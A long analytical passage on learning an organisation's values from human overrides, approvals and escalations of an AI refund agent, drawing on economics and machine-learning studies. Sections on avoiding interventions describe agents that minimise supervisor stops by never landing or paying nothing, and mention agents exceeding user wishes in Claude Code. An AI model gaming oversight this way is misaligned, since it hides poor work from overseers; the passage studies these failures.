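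The payment itself accounts for about 55% of the value that the ranking implies. Among the outcomes, consumption accounts for about 45%, and health and schooling together for less than 1%, although policy documents emphasised both. Households choose how to use the money, and the model already accounts for officials respecting those choices. A weight near zero on sick days therefore means only that the ranking gives no sign that officials valued children's health differently from parents. It doesn't establish that officials ignored the stated objective. Similarly, the positive weight on consumption means that the ranking gives it more weight than households do. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, suggests that designers may have worried that parents weren't spending enough on their children.

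Björkegren and colleagues describe the implied weights as similar to those of the surveyed residents. The signs agree on income, household size and education, but the weight against households with an educated head is about eleven times as large in the ranking as in the survey. Residents also favoured indigenous households and valued children's health more than the ranking implied. When the government revised the poverty score in 2003, the implied weight on indigenous households rose to 0.062, almost exactly the residents' figure. But the residents were answering hypothetical questions about two decades later, so the survey can't show whether either score matched public opinion at the time.

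### Goals left out of the model

The negative weight on indigenous households is more fragile than its interval suggests. Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in logarithms, so an extra peso counts for more in a poor household. When they counted every peso equally, the weight became positive, though relative to the other weights it was still much smaller than the ranking alone would imply. It was also positive when they used only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. They claim only that the programme didn't give indigenous households a higher weight, and say it may have given them a lower one. Even the first claim depends on using logarithms. It is safer to conclude that the ranking alone greatly exaggerates how much officials favoured these households.

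When consumption was left out of the model, the weights returned nearly to the raw priorities, as if officials had strongly favoured indigenous households. Firms face the same problem because an analyst rarely knows every goal behind a decision. If the model omits a benefit, the analyst can mistake the pursuit of that benefit for favouritism towards the people who receive it. Suppose that refunding a long-standing customer keeps $25 more profit than refunding a new one, and also saves $15 of staff time because long-standing customers phone to argue when refused. The $40 premium for refunding long-standing customers then equals the value of the two benefits, but an analyst who counted only the profit would report $15 of favouritism.

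An unmeasured reason for favouring someone can also be mistaken for a goal. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a policymaker who cares about the neediest households when no variable measures need. If those households also spend most of a grant on food, the model's estimates may wrongly imply that the policymaker values food consumption and treats all households equally. This problem comes from the exclusion restriction, which requires the analyst to assume that certain characteristics do not affect whom officials care about.

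Officials may also have been wrong about the gains. They needed a score to run the programme before the experiment could show who gained most, and they built it to predict which households were poor, not which would benefit. The −0.174 comes from comparing their ranking with the effects the money turned out to have, so it isn't evidence that anyone in the Mexican government cared less about indigenous people. Björkegren and colleagues allow for such mistaken beliefs and present the method as a way for policymakers to notice a mismatch and correct it.

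### When a difference in skill looks like a difference in values

Reviewers who want the same things and know the same facts about customers can still decide differently if some are better at judging claims. Suppose that 20 of every 100 claims are false, that paying a false claim costs the retailer $40, and that refusing an honest claim loses it $120 of later profit. Refusing a claim then makes sense only if it is more than 75% likely to be false.

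Reviewer A can spot every false claim, so she refuses all 20. Reviewer B is less perceptive. She finds 25 claims suspicious, but only 15 of them are false, so each has a 60% chance of being false. Refusing all 25 would save $600 and lose $1,200, so she is right to pay them. In the log, A approves 80% of claims and B approves 100%. An analyst who assumed that they were equally perceptive would conclude that B cares more about keeping customers, even though their priorities are identical.

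Taking a ratio of coefficients removes differences in randomness but doesn't solve this, because B's lack of skill also changes how much suspicion it takes for her to refuse.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied this problem among radiologists in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*. Radiologists differ widely in how often they diagnose pneumonia, and researchers have usually attributed such differences to preferences alone. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, the study's findings suggest that radiologists consider missing a case worse than treating a healthy patient by mistake. Less skilled radiologists are less sure which patients are ill, so they diagnose pneumonia more often, and part of what looks like a preference for caution is a sensible response to limited skill.

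This affects what an organisation should do about the variation. Microeconomic Insights notes that such differences have prompted calls to standardise decisions. Standardising would make sense if experts differed only in their preferences, but if the retailer told reviewer B to refuse as many claims as reviewer A does, she would turn away honest customers. Training her or giving her better evidence about each claim would help more.

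Chan and colleagues show that skill and preferences "may be partially identified" when cases reach decision-makers, such as radiologists, more or less at random. No radiologist then gets an unusually sick set of patients, so differences in their results reflect the radiologists themselves. "Partially identified" means that the data narrow the possibilities to a range, not a single answer.

The retailer could use the same idea by assigning claims by rota and comparing how often each reviewer makes each kind of mistake. A reviewer who is merely more lenient than her colleagues pays more false claims and refuses fewer honest ones. If a reviewer makes more of both mistakes, leniency alone can't explain it, and she is probably less skilled. The comparison fails if managers send the hardest claims to the best reviewers, who would then look worse than they are.

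### Whether behaviour alone could ever be enough

Everything so far assumes that people pursue their goals at least roughly competently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't do without some assumption of this kind. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A person's behaviour results from a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's biases and mistakes.
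2. An observer sees only the behaviour. To make the task as easy as possible, suppose that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.
3. For any reward function whatever, some planner would turn it into that behaviour. The proof is trivial, since one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question.
4. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any set of wants.
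5. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest.
6. The sensible explanation is more complicated, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

It follows that an observer who relies on behaviour and simplicity will tend to prefer an absurd explanation to the right one.

Suppose a support manager pays a long-standing customer $60 and refuses a new customer the same amount. The sensible reading is that she values loyalty, but her decisions also fit other explanations. She might have no goals and follow a fixed habit, or she might want only to approve this claim and refuse that one. She might also want to drive loyal customers away and be so bad at it that she always does the opposite. This last reading reverses both her goal and her competence, and it is about as simple as the sensible one because stating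 it takes only two extra minus signs.

The premises aren't equally secure. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the third. The fifth depends on how one measures simplicity. They use the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and concede that someone could contrive a programming language in which the claim is false. The sixth is a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that people disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, about what is rational. But even if the sixth premise is wrong, the reversed reading is still a problem, because it is about as simple as the sensible explanation, however complicated that is.

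An analyst can still predict what the manager will do, because all these readings predict the same decisions. The readings lead to different actions once an agent goes beyond imitating her, for example by correcting what it takes to be her mistakes. An agent that accepted the reversed reading would "correct" her by driving loyal customers away. There is also no cautious policy that is safe under every reading. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, for any policy, some reward function makes the policy's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

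Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a few minimal ones, combined with enough data, will allow an observer to infer the rest. Some are easy to accept in a firm. The retailer can assume that its managers aren't trying to lose customers, that they judge easy claims better than hard ones, and that the reasons they type are usually sincere. Each assumption can be false of a particular manager, but together they rule out absurd interpretations of the managers' decisions.

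Björkegren and colleagues had to make such an assumption. When they re-estimated their model on reweighted versions of the data, its sign could flip, so that the model treated the transfer as a harm that officials inflicted on households they disfavoured. They fixed the sign so that the transfer counted as a good, which also fitted the data better. The experiment in Mexico could establish the transfer's effects, but not whether officials intended it to help.

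### The extra data a firm would need

The retailer would first have to find out what refunds achieve. It could take claims near the even-odds point, pay a random half of them, and track what all the claimants buy over the next year. It should do this only with goodwill payments, because some customers have a legal right to a refund. The analyst would also have to adjust for the size of each refund, because the method used for PROGRESA assumes that every payment costs the same.

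This takes far more cases than fitting the original rule did. If later profit varies between customers with a standard deviation of $200, the retailer would need about 1,600 claims in each of four groups (long-standing and new customers, paid and refused) to estimate the difference between long-standing and new customers to within about $20, which would barely separate $40 from $60. A small firm may have to use an estimate from a similar business, which Björkegren and colleagues allow as a fallback, or accept that it can't tell regard from benefit.

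Beliefs are easier to measure. Before deciding, a reviewer could enter how likely she thinks the customer is to buy again with the refund and without it, and the retailer could later compare her forecasts with what customers did. Suppose the retailer finds that refunds to long-standing customers keep $60 more profit than refunds to new ones, and tells a random half of its reviewers. If the premium rises from $40 towards $60 among those reviewers, they had underestimated the difference. If it stays at $40, either they favour long-standing customers less than the profit would justify or they don't believe the figure. The retailer could find out which by asking for a second round of forecasts.

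The retailer could measure each reviewer's skill by mixing in test claims it already knows to be honest or false, and seeing how often the reviewer gets them right. It can't learn this from ordinary claims alone, because it seldom finds out whether a customer it refused was telling the truth.

To find goals missing from the model, the retailer would have to ask its managers what else a refund achieves, such as shortening a phone call or avoiding an angry review, and start recording those benefits. The analyst can then refit the model with and without each benefit. If long-standing customers appear favoured in only some versions, an agent shouldn't yet treat favouring them as one of the retailer's priorities.

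## What an override or correction reveals

Because the agent proposes first, the retailer's log records the proposals managers rejected as well as what they paid. How much an analyst can learn from a rejected proposal depends on how the manager rejected it.

The £80 order arrived nine days late, and the agent proposed an £8 credit. If credits are in whole pounds and can't exceed the value of the order, there are 81 possible sums, including zero.

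| Response | What the manager does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts the agent partway through its chat with the customer | Something about where the chat was heading, which may not be the £8 |
| Rejection | Refuses the £8 credit | £8, which leaves 80 other sums |
| Replacement | Discards the proposal and writes her own, with a £20 credit | £8, and any other sum she considered and thought worse than £20 |
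| Edit | Changes £8 to £20 and keeps the apology | The same sums, and probably any serious fault in the apology |

A correction, whether a replacement or an edit, shows that the manager preferred £20 to £8, but not that she thought £20 was the best sum. If the value of a credit falls equally with distance above or below some ideal sum, her choice implies that the ideal is above £14, the halfway point, and it could be £30. An analyst can rule out all 80 other sums only by assuming that she looked for the best one instead of typing the first reasonable figure.

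*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for learning from doctors and nurses who override an AI system's recommendations. It ranks edits as the most useful response, because an edit suggests that the proposal was roughly right and shows which way it should move. The first inference is doubtful at the refund desk, where changing one field can multiply the credit by two and a half. The paper also recommends linking each rejection to what the person did next. If a manager rejects the £8 and then pays £20 through another system, linking the two entries shows that the manager corrected the amount to £20.

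A rejected proposal is worth keeping even when the log has the replacement. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) trained a simulated car with an expert that took over when the car was heading for trouble. The expert in this test was also a trained program. For each takeover, they stored a pair of actions, the one the car was about to take and the one the expert took instead. A car that learned from these pairs reached its destination in 81% of test runs, against 42% for one that only copied the expert. When they replaced the rejected actions with random ones, the success rate fell to 38%. A retailer whose database overwrites £8 with £20 may be losing similar information.

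Cai and colleagues also had to decide how far each correction should apply. They assumed the expert would have wanted the same action in the next few situations the car was likely to reach. Extending a correction over four steps worked best in the driving task, and much longer extensions did worse because the expert's action no longer suited the situation. Similarly, a £20 credit for a third late parcel is probably a fair guide to another customer's third late parcel, but a poor guide to a first one. Cai and colleagues also assumed the expert always knows the best action, but a support manager with a queue of customers may not.

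### Avoiding overrides without doing the job

The simplest way for an agent to learn from overrides is to try to avoid them. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show why this can fail. In one of their experiments, a program learns to fly a simulated lunar lander while a supervisor stops the flight if the lander descends too fast near the ground. The program can avoid being stopped either by landing gently or by never coming down. When trained with RLIF, an earlier method that rewards only avoiding interventions, it learned to keep the lander away from the ground.

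A refund agent could do the same. Suppose it can credit £0, £20 or £60 for a certain kind of late parcel, and the manager steps in only when it offers £60. Its possible behaviours form a triangle whose corners are "always £0", "always £20" and "always £60", and mixtures of these fill the rest. The manager never intervenes if the agent's behaviour is on the side joining "always £0" and "always £20". An agent that has stopped paying anyone is on that side, so its override rate is zero.

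The general result has the same shape. For any way of behaving, let *d*(*s*, *a*) be the share of the time that the agent spends in situation *s* taking action *a*, with later steps counting for less. Let *φ*(*s*, *a*) be the chance that the supervisor intervenes there. The intervention rate is then:

*I*(*d*) = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*) × *φ*(*s*, *a*)

The achievable values of *d* form a polytope, the triangle's equivalent in many dimensions. Because *I* is a weighted sum, it is lowest on a face of the polytope. This face may be a single corner, an edge or something larger. Learning to avoid interventions only gets the agent onto this face, which leaves one behaviour if the face is a corner but many if it is larger, and some of those may be bad.

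Pronovost and colleagues call an intervention strategy *informative* if all the behaviours on the face do about equally well at the real task. They measure this by the largest difference in true reward between any two of these behaviours, so a smaller difference means more informative interventions. If a £20 credit gains the retailer £15 on average and a refusal loses it £10, the difference is £25 per case. If the manager also stepped in whenever the agent offered nothing, only "always £20" would remain on the face, and the difference would be zero. However, calculating the difference requires knowing the true reward, which the analyst is trying to find out.

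Their own method, RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), penalises both interventions and departures from the agent's earlier behaviour (the prior policy). Suppose the refund agent used to credit £0 in 10% of these cases, £20 in 50% and £60 in 40%. If the second penalty is very small compared with the first, RIFT eliminates the £60 credits and keeps the others in their old proportions, so the agent pays £20 about 83% of the time. RLIF does not favour £20 over £0, and would choose each half the time according to the analysis by Pronovost and colleagues.

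They compared the success rates of the two methods on the lander under several kinds of supervision.

| Supervision | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt stops | 62% | 99% |
| Stops arrive 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Supervisor misses each fault with 99% probability | 20% | 95% |
| 99% chance of a needless stop in each flight | 59% | 61% |

RIFT still worked well when supervisors stopped a flight too late or failed to stop it. Needless stops did more harm because each one ends the flight, so there is no record of what would have happened next. All the supervisors were simulated, and people may intervene less consistently.

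RIFT's advantage comes from the prior policy, so it disappears if the prior policy adds nothing useful. Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior policy on interventions alone. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate. They also prove that no rule for choosing among the remaining behaviours is right for every goal, because whichever behaviour the rule picks, another on the same face does better under some possible reward.

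At the retailer, the prior policy might be the written refund policy or the managers' past decisions. Where nobody overrides the agent, it would take its trade-offs, and any bad habits, from that source. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that the agent is pursuing what the retailer wants.

How much overrides reveal also depends on how bad a proposal has to be before someone acts. In the main experiments, the supervisor stepped in when an action fell short of the best one by more than a set threshold, and lowering the threshold made the interventions more informative. For people, the threshold probably rises with the effort an override takes. University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* describes a study of hotel pricing in which managers struggled to adjust room prices because they received so many recommendations. They may have left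 some prices alone that they would have changed if they had had time.

### Five causes of an override

Knowing what a reviewer preferred doesn't tell us why she preferred it. Singh and colleagues distinguish five causes, each of which calls for a change to a different part of the system. In their main example, an AI system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for a patient with heart failure. Guidelines support the drug, which reduces the risk of hospital admission by about 26%. The refund examples below are not from their paper.

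| Cause | Clinical example | At the refund desk | What to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says she isn't taking her medication, which isn't in the chart | The customer phoned to say that the late parcel was also broken | The information the system receives |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The manager thinks £8 is too little for a third late parcel | The estimate of what is valuable |
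| Workflow | No time to advise the patient today | The manager puts a claim off until Monday | Nothing; leave the case out |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Finance must approve refunds above £500 | The rules the system knows about |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on this drug, so he refers her to a specialist | A new manager can't judge an electrical fault, so she passes the claim on | The estimate of the reviewer's skill; offer support |

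*Reviewer capability* here means a person's ability to judge a given kind of proposal and to carry it out. It varies by subject, so a manager who is good with proposals about late parcels may be poor with ones about faulty kettles.

Under this scheme, only judgement overrides are direct evidence of what the system should value. If the retailer's agent treated every override as a judgement, it would learn from the broken parcel to give more money for late deliveries, instead of learning to ask about breakages.

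The scheme discards workflow overrides too readily, at least for an analyst who wants to know an organisation's practised priorities. Managers who approve small claims without checking them are trading money for time. If the analyst filters out every decision affected by a shortage of time, the estimate will omit that trade-off. Protocol overrides can also reflect a priority, but it is that of whoever wrote the protocol, not the reviewer who follows it.

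Reviewers rarely say which cause applies. Singh and colleagues would infer it from the alternative the reviewer chose, her past overrides, what her colleagues do with similar proposals and any reason she selected from a short list. A manager who hands every electrical claim to someone else but handles the rest herself probably lacks the knowledge to judge them. If she overrides the agent's proposal on just one such claim, context or judgement is a more likely cause. Because these clues are imperfect, the system would give each cause a probability instead of choosing one.

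### How much one override should count

Singh and colleagues use a version of the logit formula. If a reviewer can choose between the system's recommendation and an alternative, the probability that she prefers the alternative is:

P(alternative) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference))

β measures how sharply the reviewer's choices respond to the value of the alternative minus the value of the recommendation. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and when it is very high, she almost always picks the better option. In the framework, β rises linearly with capability. Its minimum is above zero because even an unskilled reviewer's choices contain some information. The framework also lets value depend on the situation and on how the organisation gets paid.

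If the alternative is better by 1 unit and β is 3, the odds that a reviewer overrides are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1. If β is 0.5, the odds are about 1.6 to 1.

The same odds determine how much an analyst should learn from an override. Suppose she starts out thinking that the alternative and the recommendation are equally likely to be better by 1 unit. One override by the skilled reviewer should move her to odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the alternative, while one by the unskilled reviewer should move her only to 1.6 to 1. Six unskilled reviewers, making independent errors, would all have to override to provide as much evidence as one skilled reviewer.

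This weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*, in which a system stops giving good advice because it is difficult to carry out. In their example, 35 of 50 primary care doctors override the recommendation to start the heart failure drug because they aren't confident they can manage the treatment. A system that weighted every override equally would treat the drug as a poor choice and stop recommending it. With capability weights, the 15 doctors who accepted the recommendation would count for more than the 35 who didn't.

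### Whether the weighting solves the problem

The formula can't produce the situation it is supposed to correct for. If the drug is the better option and β is positive, each doctor's chance of overriding the advice is below 50%. Lowering β brings that chance closer to 50% but never past it. Even at 50%, the chance that 35 or more of 50 doctors would override is about 1 in 300. Singh and colleagues also imagine override rates of 55% among mid-career nurse practitioners and 80% among early-career ones, but neither rate is possible under the formula if the advice is right.

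The weighting can still give the right answer in this example. If β is 3 for the 15 who accept and 0.5 for the 35 who override, the best-fitting estimate favours the drug by about 0.43 units, although it predicts that only about 16 of the 35 would override, when all of them did. But with the same values of β, the estimate turns against the drug once 43 of the 50 override it. The training objective that Singh and colleagues give also weights each decision by capability, which can raise that threshold but doesn't remove it. More data of the same kind wouldn't average out the error.

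The trouble is that the formula treats a lack of skill as noise. A doctor who doesn't trust herself with a drug isn't choosing at random. She is avoiding it, and so will the next doctor who feels the same way. A model could represent this with a separate term, *h*, for the pull of the easier option:

log-odds of an override = *h* − β × (value of the recommendation − value of the alternative)

If the recommendation is better by 1 unit, an inexperienced reviewer with a β of 0.5 and an *h* of 1.9 would override it about 80% of the time. A skilled reviewer with a β of 3 and an *h* of zero would override it about 5% of the time.

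Other parts of the framework partly answer this. The most useful is sorting overrides by cause, because Singh and colleagues give capability overrides less weight when they estimate value. If the sorting is accurate, it hardly matters that the formula can't explain those overrides. But the sorting relies partly on what highly capable colleagues do, so the system must already have identified them. It estimates each person's capability from how well its current estimate of value predicts their decisions. If its first estimate of value matches the majority's view, the 35 doctors who override will look predictable and therefore capable, and the other 15 will look incompetent. Starting with capability estimates based on credentials and experience should help, but only if those reliably indicate skill and the system doesn't abandon the estimates too quickly. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that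 they haven't established whether the combined procedure settles on a stable answer.

Singh and colleagues also propose checking the finished model against patient outcomes. If the actions it ranks higher are associated with worse outcomes, they would reject it and start again with firmer assumptions about who is capable. This could catch a reversed conclusion, provided that patients who got the drug can be fairly compared with patients whose doctors referred them elsewhere. They say this comparison needs proper methods for establishing cause and effect, because the two groups may differ in how ill they are.

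Even a fair comparison might not settle what to recommend to a particular doctor. The drug may work well when an experienced doctor manages it and badly when a nervous one does, but the framework's measure of value doesn't depend on who carries out the treatment. A doctor who lacks the skill may therefore be right to refer the patient, much as the less perceptive reviewer in the earlier refund example was right to pay every claim.

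A firm could test for this kind of override by making the proposal easier to carry out. Singh and colleagues suggest showing an inexperienced clinician the relevant test results and a dosing schedule alongside the recommendation. The retailer could attach a fault-finding checklist to a random half of its electrical claims. If new managers then override the agent less often on those claims than on the rest, at least some of their overrides were due to a lack of capability. If they override it equally often on both halves, they may disagree with the proposals or know something that the agent doesn't, or the checklist may be a bad one.

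Two dangers would remain. Experienced reviewers may share a bad habit, which capability weights would amplify. At Kerr's insurance company, the most experienced clerks might have been the most likely to pay when in doubt. Also, once a system stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so the system gets no evidence that it was wrong to stop. Its override rate would look excellent, as the lander's did. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally bringing back dropped recommendations and checking the system's advice against outside guidelines.

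*Learning from Disagreement* reports no validation of any of this. The doctors and override rates in its examples are illustrative, and its authors, who work at a company called Altitude, say tests of specific predictions are under way. The list of causes is useful even without the formula, because it gives a firm explanations to check before it changes what an agent values.

### What managers' deviations revealed in two field studies

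*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and hiring managers could ignore it. Staff turnover was a serious problem at these firms, where half the workers stayed 99 days or less. The 2017 version of the paper reports that introducing the test lengthened workers' stays by just over 25%.

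The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. They divided the number of exceptions by the most the manager could have made with those applicants. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions.

A manager might make an exception because she learned something in the interview that the test had missed, or because she wants something other than what the firm wants. Hoffman and colleagues describe her satisfaction with a hire as:

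*U* = (1 − *k*) × *a* + *k* × *b*

Here *a* is the applicant's value to the firm, *b* is whatever else appeals to the manager and *k* is her bias. Suppose *k* is 0.3 and she is choosing between a green applicant who would stay 112 days and a yellow one who would stay 100. If the yellow applicant shares her interests, which she values at 50 on the same scale, he scores 85 and the green applicant scores about 78. She hires the yellow applicant, and the firm loses 12 days.

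Better information and stronger bias both lead managers to make more exceptions, but better information improves the quality of hires and bias lowers it. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when the applicants had similar scores. If these managers had made exceptions only when they knew better than the test, their hires should have stayed longer. They also don't seem to have accepted shorter tenure in return for higher productivity, because exceptions weren't linked to higher output in the firms that measured output per hour.

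They conclude that managers overruled the test partly out of bias or error, and not only because they were better informed. Some of the exceptions may still have been good ones. The finding also doesn't show what the managers wanted, because *b* covers both a preference for certain people and overconfidence in judging interviews. In either case, an agent that learned from their exceptions would probably have hired people who left sooner.

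The comparison is observational, and the researchers could see who was hired but not who received an offer. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have overruled the test. The researchers compared managers at the same location to reduce this and similar problems. Missing information about offers would also matter in other logs.

The managers in the second study also seem to have overruled good advice because of bias, but the bias came from their habits and attention, not their incentives. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied the fashion retailer Zara, where a system recommended clearance prices and managers made the final decision. The goal was to maximise revenue. A pilot in 2008 had raised revenue by almost 6%, but when Zara introduced the system more widely in 2010, managers often ignored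 it.

When managers deviated from the system, they followed their earlier method of watching how fast stock was selling and trying to limit the number of prices they had to set. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional week that stock would take to run out was associated with a 2.3% increase in the probability of a deviation and a 10.8% increase in its size. For each additional price to set, the increases were 6.8% in probability and 22.6% in size. In franchises, managers with more prices to set were, if anything, slightly more likely to follow the system.

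Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute these overrides to habit and to the figures that Zara's managers noticed most, rather than to a conflict between the system's goal and the managers' costs or incentives. An analyst who had only the overrides might instead conclude that the managers cared more about clearing stock than about revenue.

Two changes to the screen support their explanation. Zara first displayed the revenue measure that the system was maximising, but this had no significant effect on how often managers followed its advice. It then added a reference point that made the measure easier to interpret. With both changes in place, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. According to UCLA Anderson Review, managers responsible for Zara's own stores changed their behaviour only slightly, because they had already begun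 to take the measure into account.

If franchise managers had been firmly committed to clearing stock, a clearer revenue figure shouldn't have changed their decisions. But they still departed from about 44% of the recommendations, so what they noticed on the screen explains only part of their behaviour. The rest could come from goals the system left out or local knowledge it lacked.

The refund desk could have the same problem. If its screen shows the queue length in large figures and omits refund cost, managers' corrections may favour speed more than they would if both numbers were shown. The retailer should record what the screen displayed at each override, and test a different display before turning the pattern into a written rule for the agent.

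## What approvals and escalations reveal

Most entries in the refund desk's log are approvals, but an approval doesn't always mean that a manager agreed with the agent. She may have clicked "approve" without looking at the proposal, in which case her click reveals nothing about the refund. Escalations take more effort, so people rarely make them by accident. But they are also hard to interpret, because people escalate for several reasons, some of which have little to do with what the retailer values.

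### How much an approval is worth

Suppose reviewers approve 95% of the acceptable proposals they read, 10% of the unacceptable ones they read, and every proposal they don't read. If they read every proposal, an acceptable one is 9.5 times as likely to be approved as an unacceptable one, so each approval multiplies the odds that the proposal was acceptable by 9.5.

If reviewers read only a fifth of the proposals and approve the rest unread, they approve 99% of the acceptable ones and 82% of the unacceptable ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is acceptable by only 1.2. A rejection is equally informative whether they read all the proposals or a fifth of them. Reviewers who read everything reject 5% of acceptable proposals and 90% of unacceptable ones, and those who read a fifth reject 1% and 18%. In both cases, a rejection multiplies the odds that a proposal is unacceptable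 by 18.

The table shows what this means if 90% of the agent's proposals are acceptable to begin with.

| | All proposals read | A fifth read |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals approved | 86.5% | 97.3% |
| Chance that an approved proposal is acceptable | 98.8% | 91.6% |
| Chance that a rejected proposal is acceptable | 33.3% | 33.3% |

When reviewers read only a fifth of the proposals, the agent looks better because more of its proposals get approved, but an approval raises the analyst's confidence only from 90% to 91.6%. About 12 such approvals of similar proposals would provide as much evidence as one approval from reviewers who read every proposal.

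A high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is reading, because careful reviewers would also approve about 97% of proposals if 98% were acceptable and they passed nearly all of those. The 18 to 1 ratio assumes that reviewers never reject a proposal unread. If reviewers who read a fifth of proposals also reject 2% of the rest, by accident or to clear a queue, a rejection favours "unacceptable" by only about 7.5 to 1.

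People also don't usually choose at random what to read. Suppose managers at the American site approve claims below $50 without reading them and read the larger ones. Approvals of the larger claims are then worth 9.5 to 1 as evidence and approvals of the smaller ones are worth nothing, so an average over the whole log would be wrong about both. If 10% of claims are unacceptable and reading stops 90% of those, checking a $50 claim saves $4.50 on average (ignoring good claims that a reader would wrongly refuse). By setting the threshold at $50, the managers are acting as if a check cost about $4.50 of their time.

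### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Programming provides some unusually detailed figures on inattentive approval. In Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, an agent writes and runs code on a developer's machine. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts, and described an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, puts the figure at 97%. Users are much more selective when the agent sets out a plan and asks for approval, rejecting it 39% of the time.

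Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex. The contrast with how they respond to plans is only weak evidence of this, because most commands are routine, whereas a plan gives a developer more to disagree with and is easy to send back.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

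The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Even if they approved every safe one, an approval would favour "safe" by only 1.16 to 1. This upper limit fell from about 1.2 early in a session to 1.05 after 50 prompts, when an approval was almost no evidence that a command was safe.

These figures come from the vendor, Anthropic, which published them to support replacing manual approval with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. People who click quickly see more prompts, so the fall over the session may also be partly due to which testers got that far. A shell command is harder to read than a proposal to refund $18, so the retailer shouldn't assume its managers miss 86% of bad proposals.

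The retailer could estimate how often its managers approve faulty proposals by using test claims like those that measure reviewers' skill. If it plants 100 proposals with obvious faults and managers reject 18, they approve about 82% of faulty proposals of that kind, so an approval favours "acceptable" over "faulty" by at most about 1.2 to 1. For the analyst, the approval is equally weak evidence whether managers didn't look or looked and missed the fault. But the retailer needs to know which happened, because managers who didn't look may need a shorter queue and managers who missed the fault may need training.

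Some approvals come from a standing rule rather than a decision about the case. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving certain commands in advance, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A support manager might similarly tick a box that says "always approve credits under $20". The log would then contain hundreds of approvals from one decision, perhaps made months earlier, and the analyst should count them as one.

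People can also read too much into an approval that someone did consider. A manager who pays $60 for one broken coffee machine hasn't agreed to pay $60 for every broken one. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its automated check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission.

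### Why a superior consents without looking

Approving without reading can be sensible. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a subordinate looks for projects and proposes one to a superior, who can always overrule him. If the superior has found out what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite. If she hasn't, she accepts his proposal, because an alternative picked blindly could be much worse. He then has real authority, although she still has formal authority.

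How hard she tries to find out depends on what she would gain:

gain from being informed = (1 − *αe*) × *B*

*B* is what the best project is worth to her, *e* is the chance that the subordinate has found something to propose, and *α* is the share of *B* that she gets on average when his preferred project is chosen. She has less reason to look when the stakes are low or when his interests are close to hers.

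A refund agent always has a proposal, so *e* is 1. Suppose the right decision on a typical claim is worth $20 to the retailer and the agent's proposals achieve 80% of that on average. Perfect information about a claim is then worth $4. If reading the claim takes three minutes and costs $1.50, the manager should read it. Once the agent's proposals achieve 95%, the information is worth only $1 and she should stop reading claims. So as an agent improves, its approval rate rises and each approval provides less evidence, even if every manager behaves sensibly.

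Approvals can mislead anyone who trains an agent on them. When managers approve without reading, the log records the agent's priorities under the managers' names. Suppose the agent credits $8 for every late parcel and managers approve 80% of these credits without reading the claims. A model fitted to the approvals would imply that managers think $8 is about right, and the next version of the agent would use the same figure, apparently with human support. Managers' corrections would move the estimate closer to what they want, but only on the claims they read.

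In Aghion and Tirole's model, superiors are more likely to approve a proposal uninformed when they have many subordinates or must decide quickly, because they investigate each proposal less. An analyst could therefore give more weight to an approval from a quiet morning than to one from the last ten minutes of a shift with 60 claims waiting. Aghion and Tirole also argue that a firm does best when its superiors are somewhat overloaded, because subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they expect less interference. That benefit probably doesn't apply to a software agent, because less checking gives it no reason to work harder.

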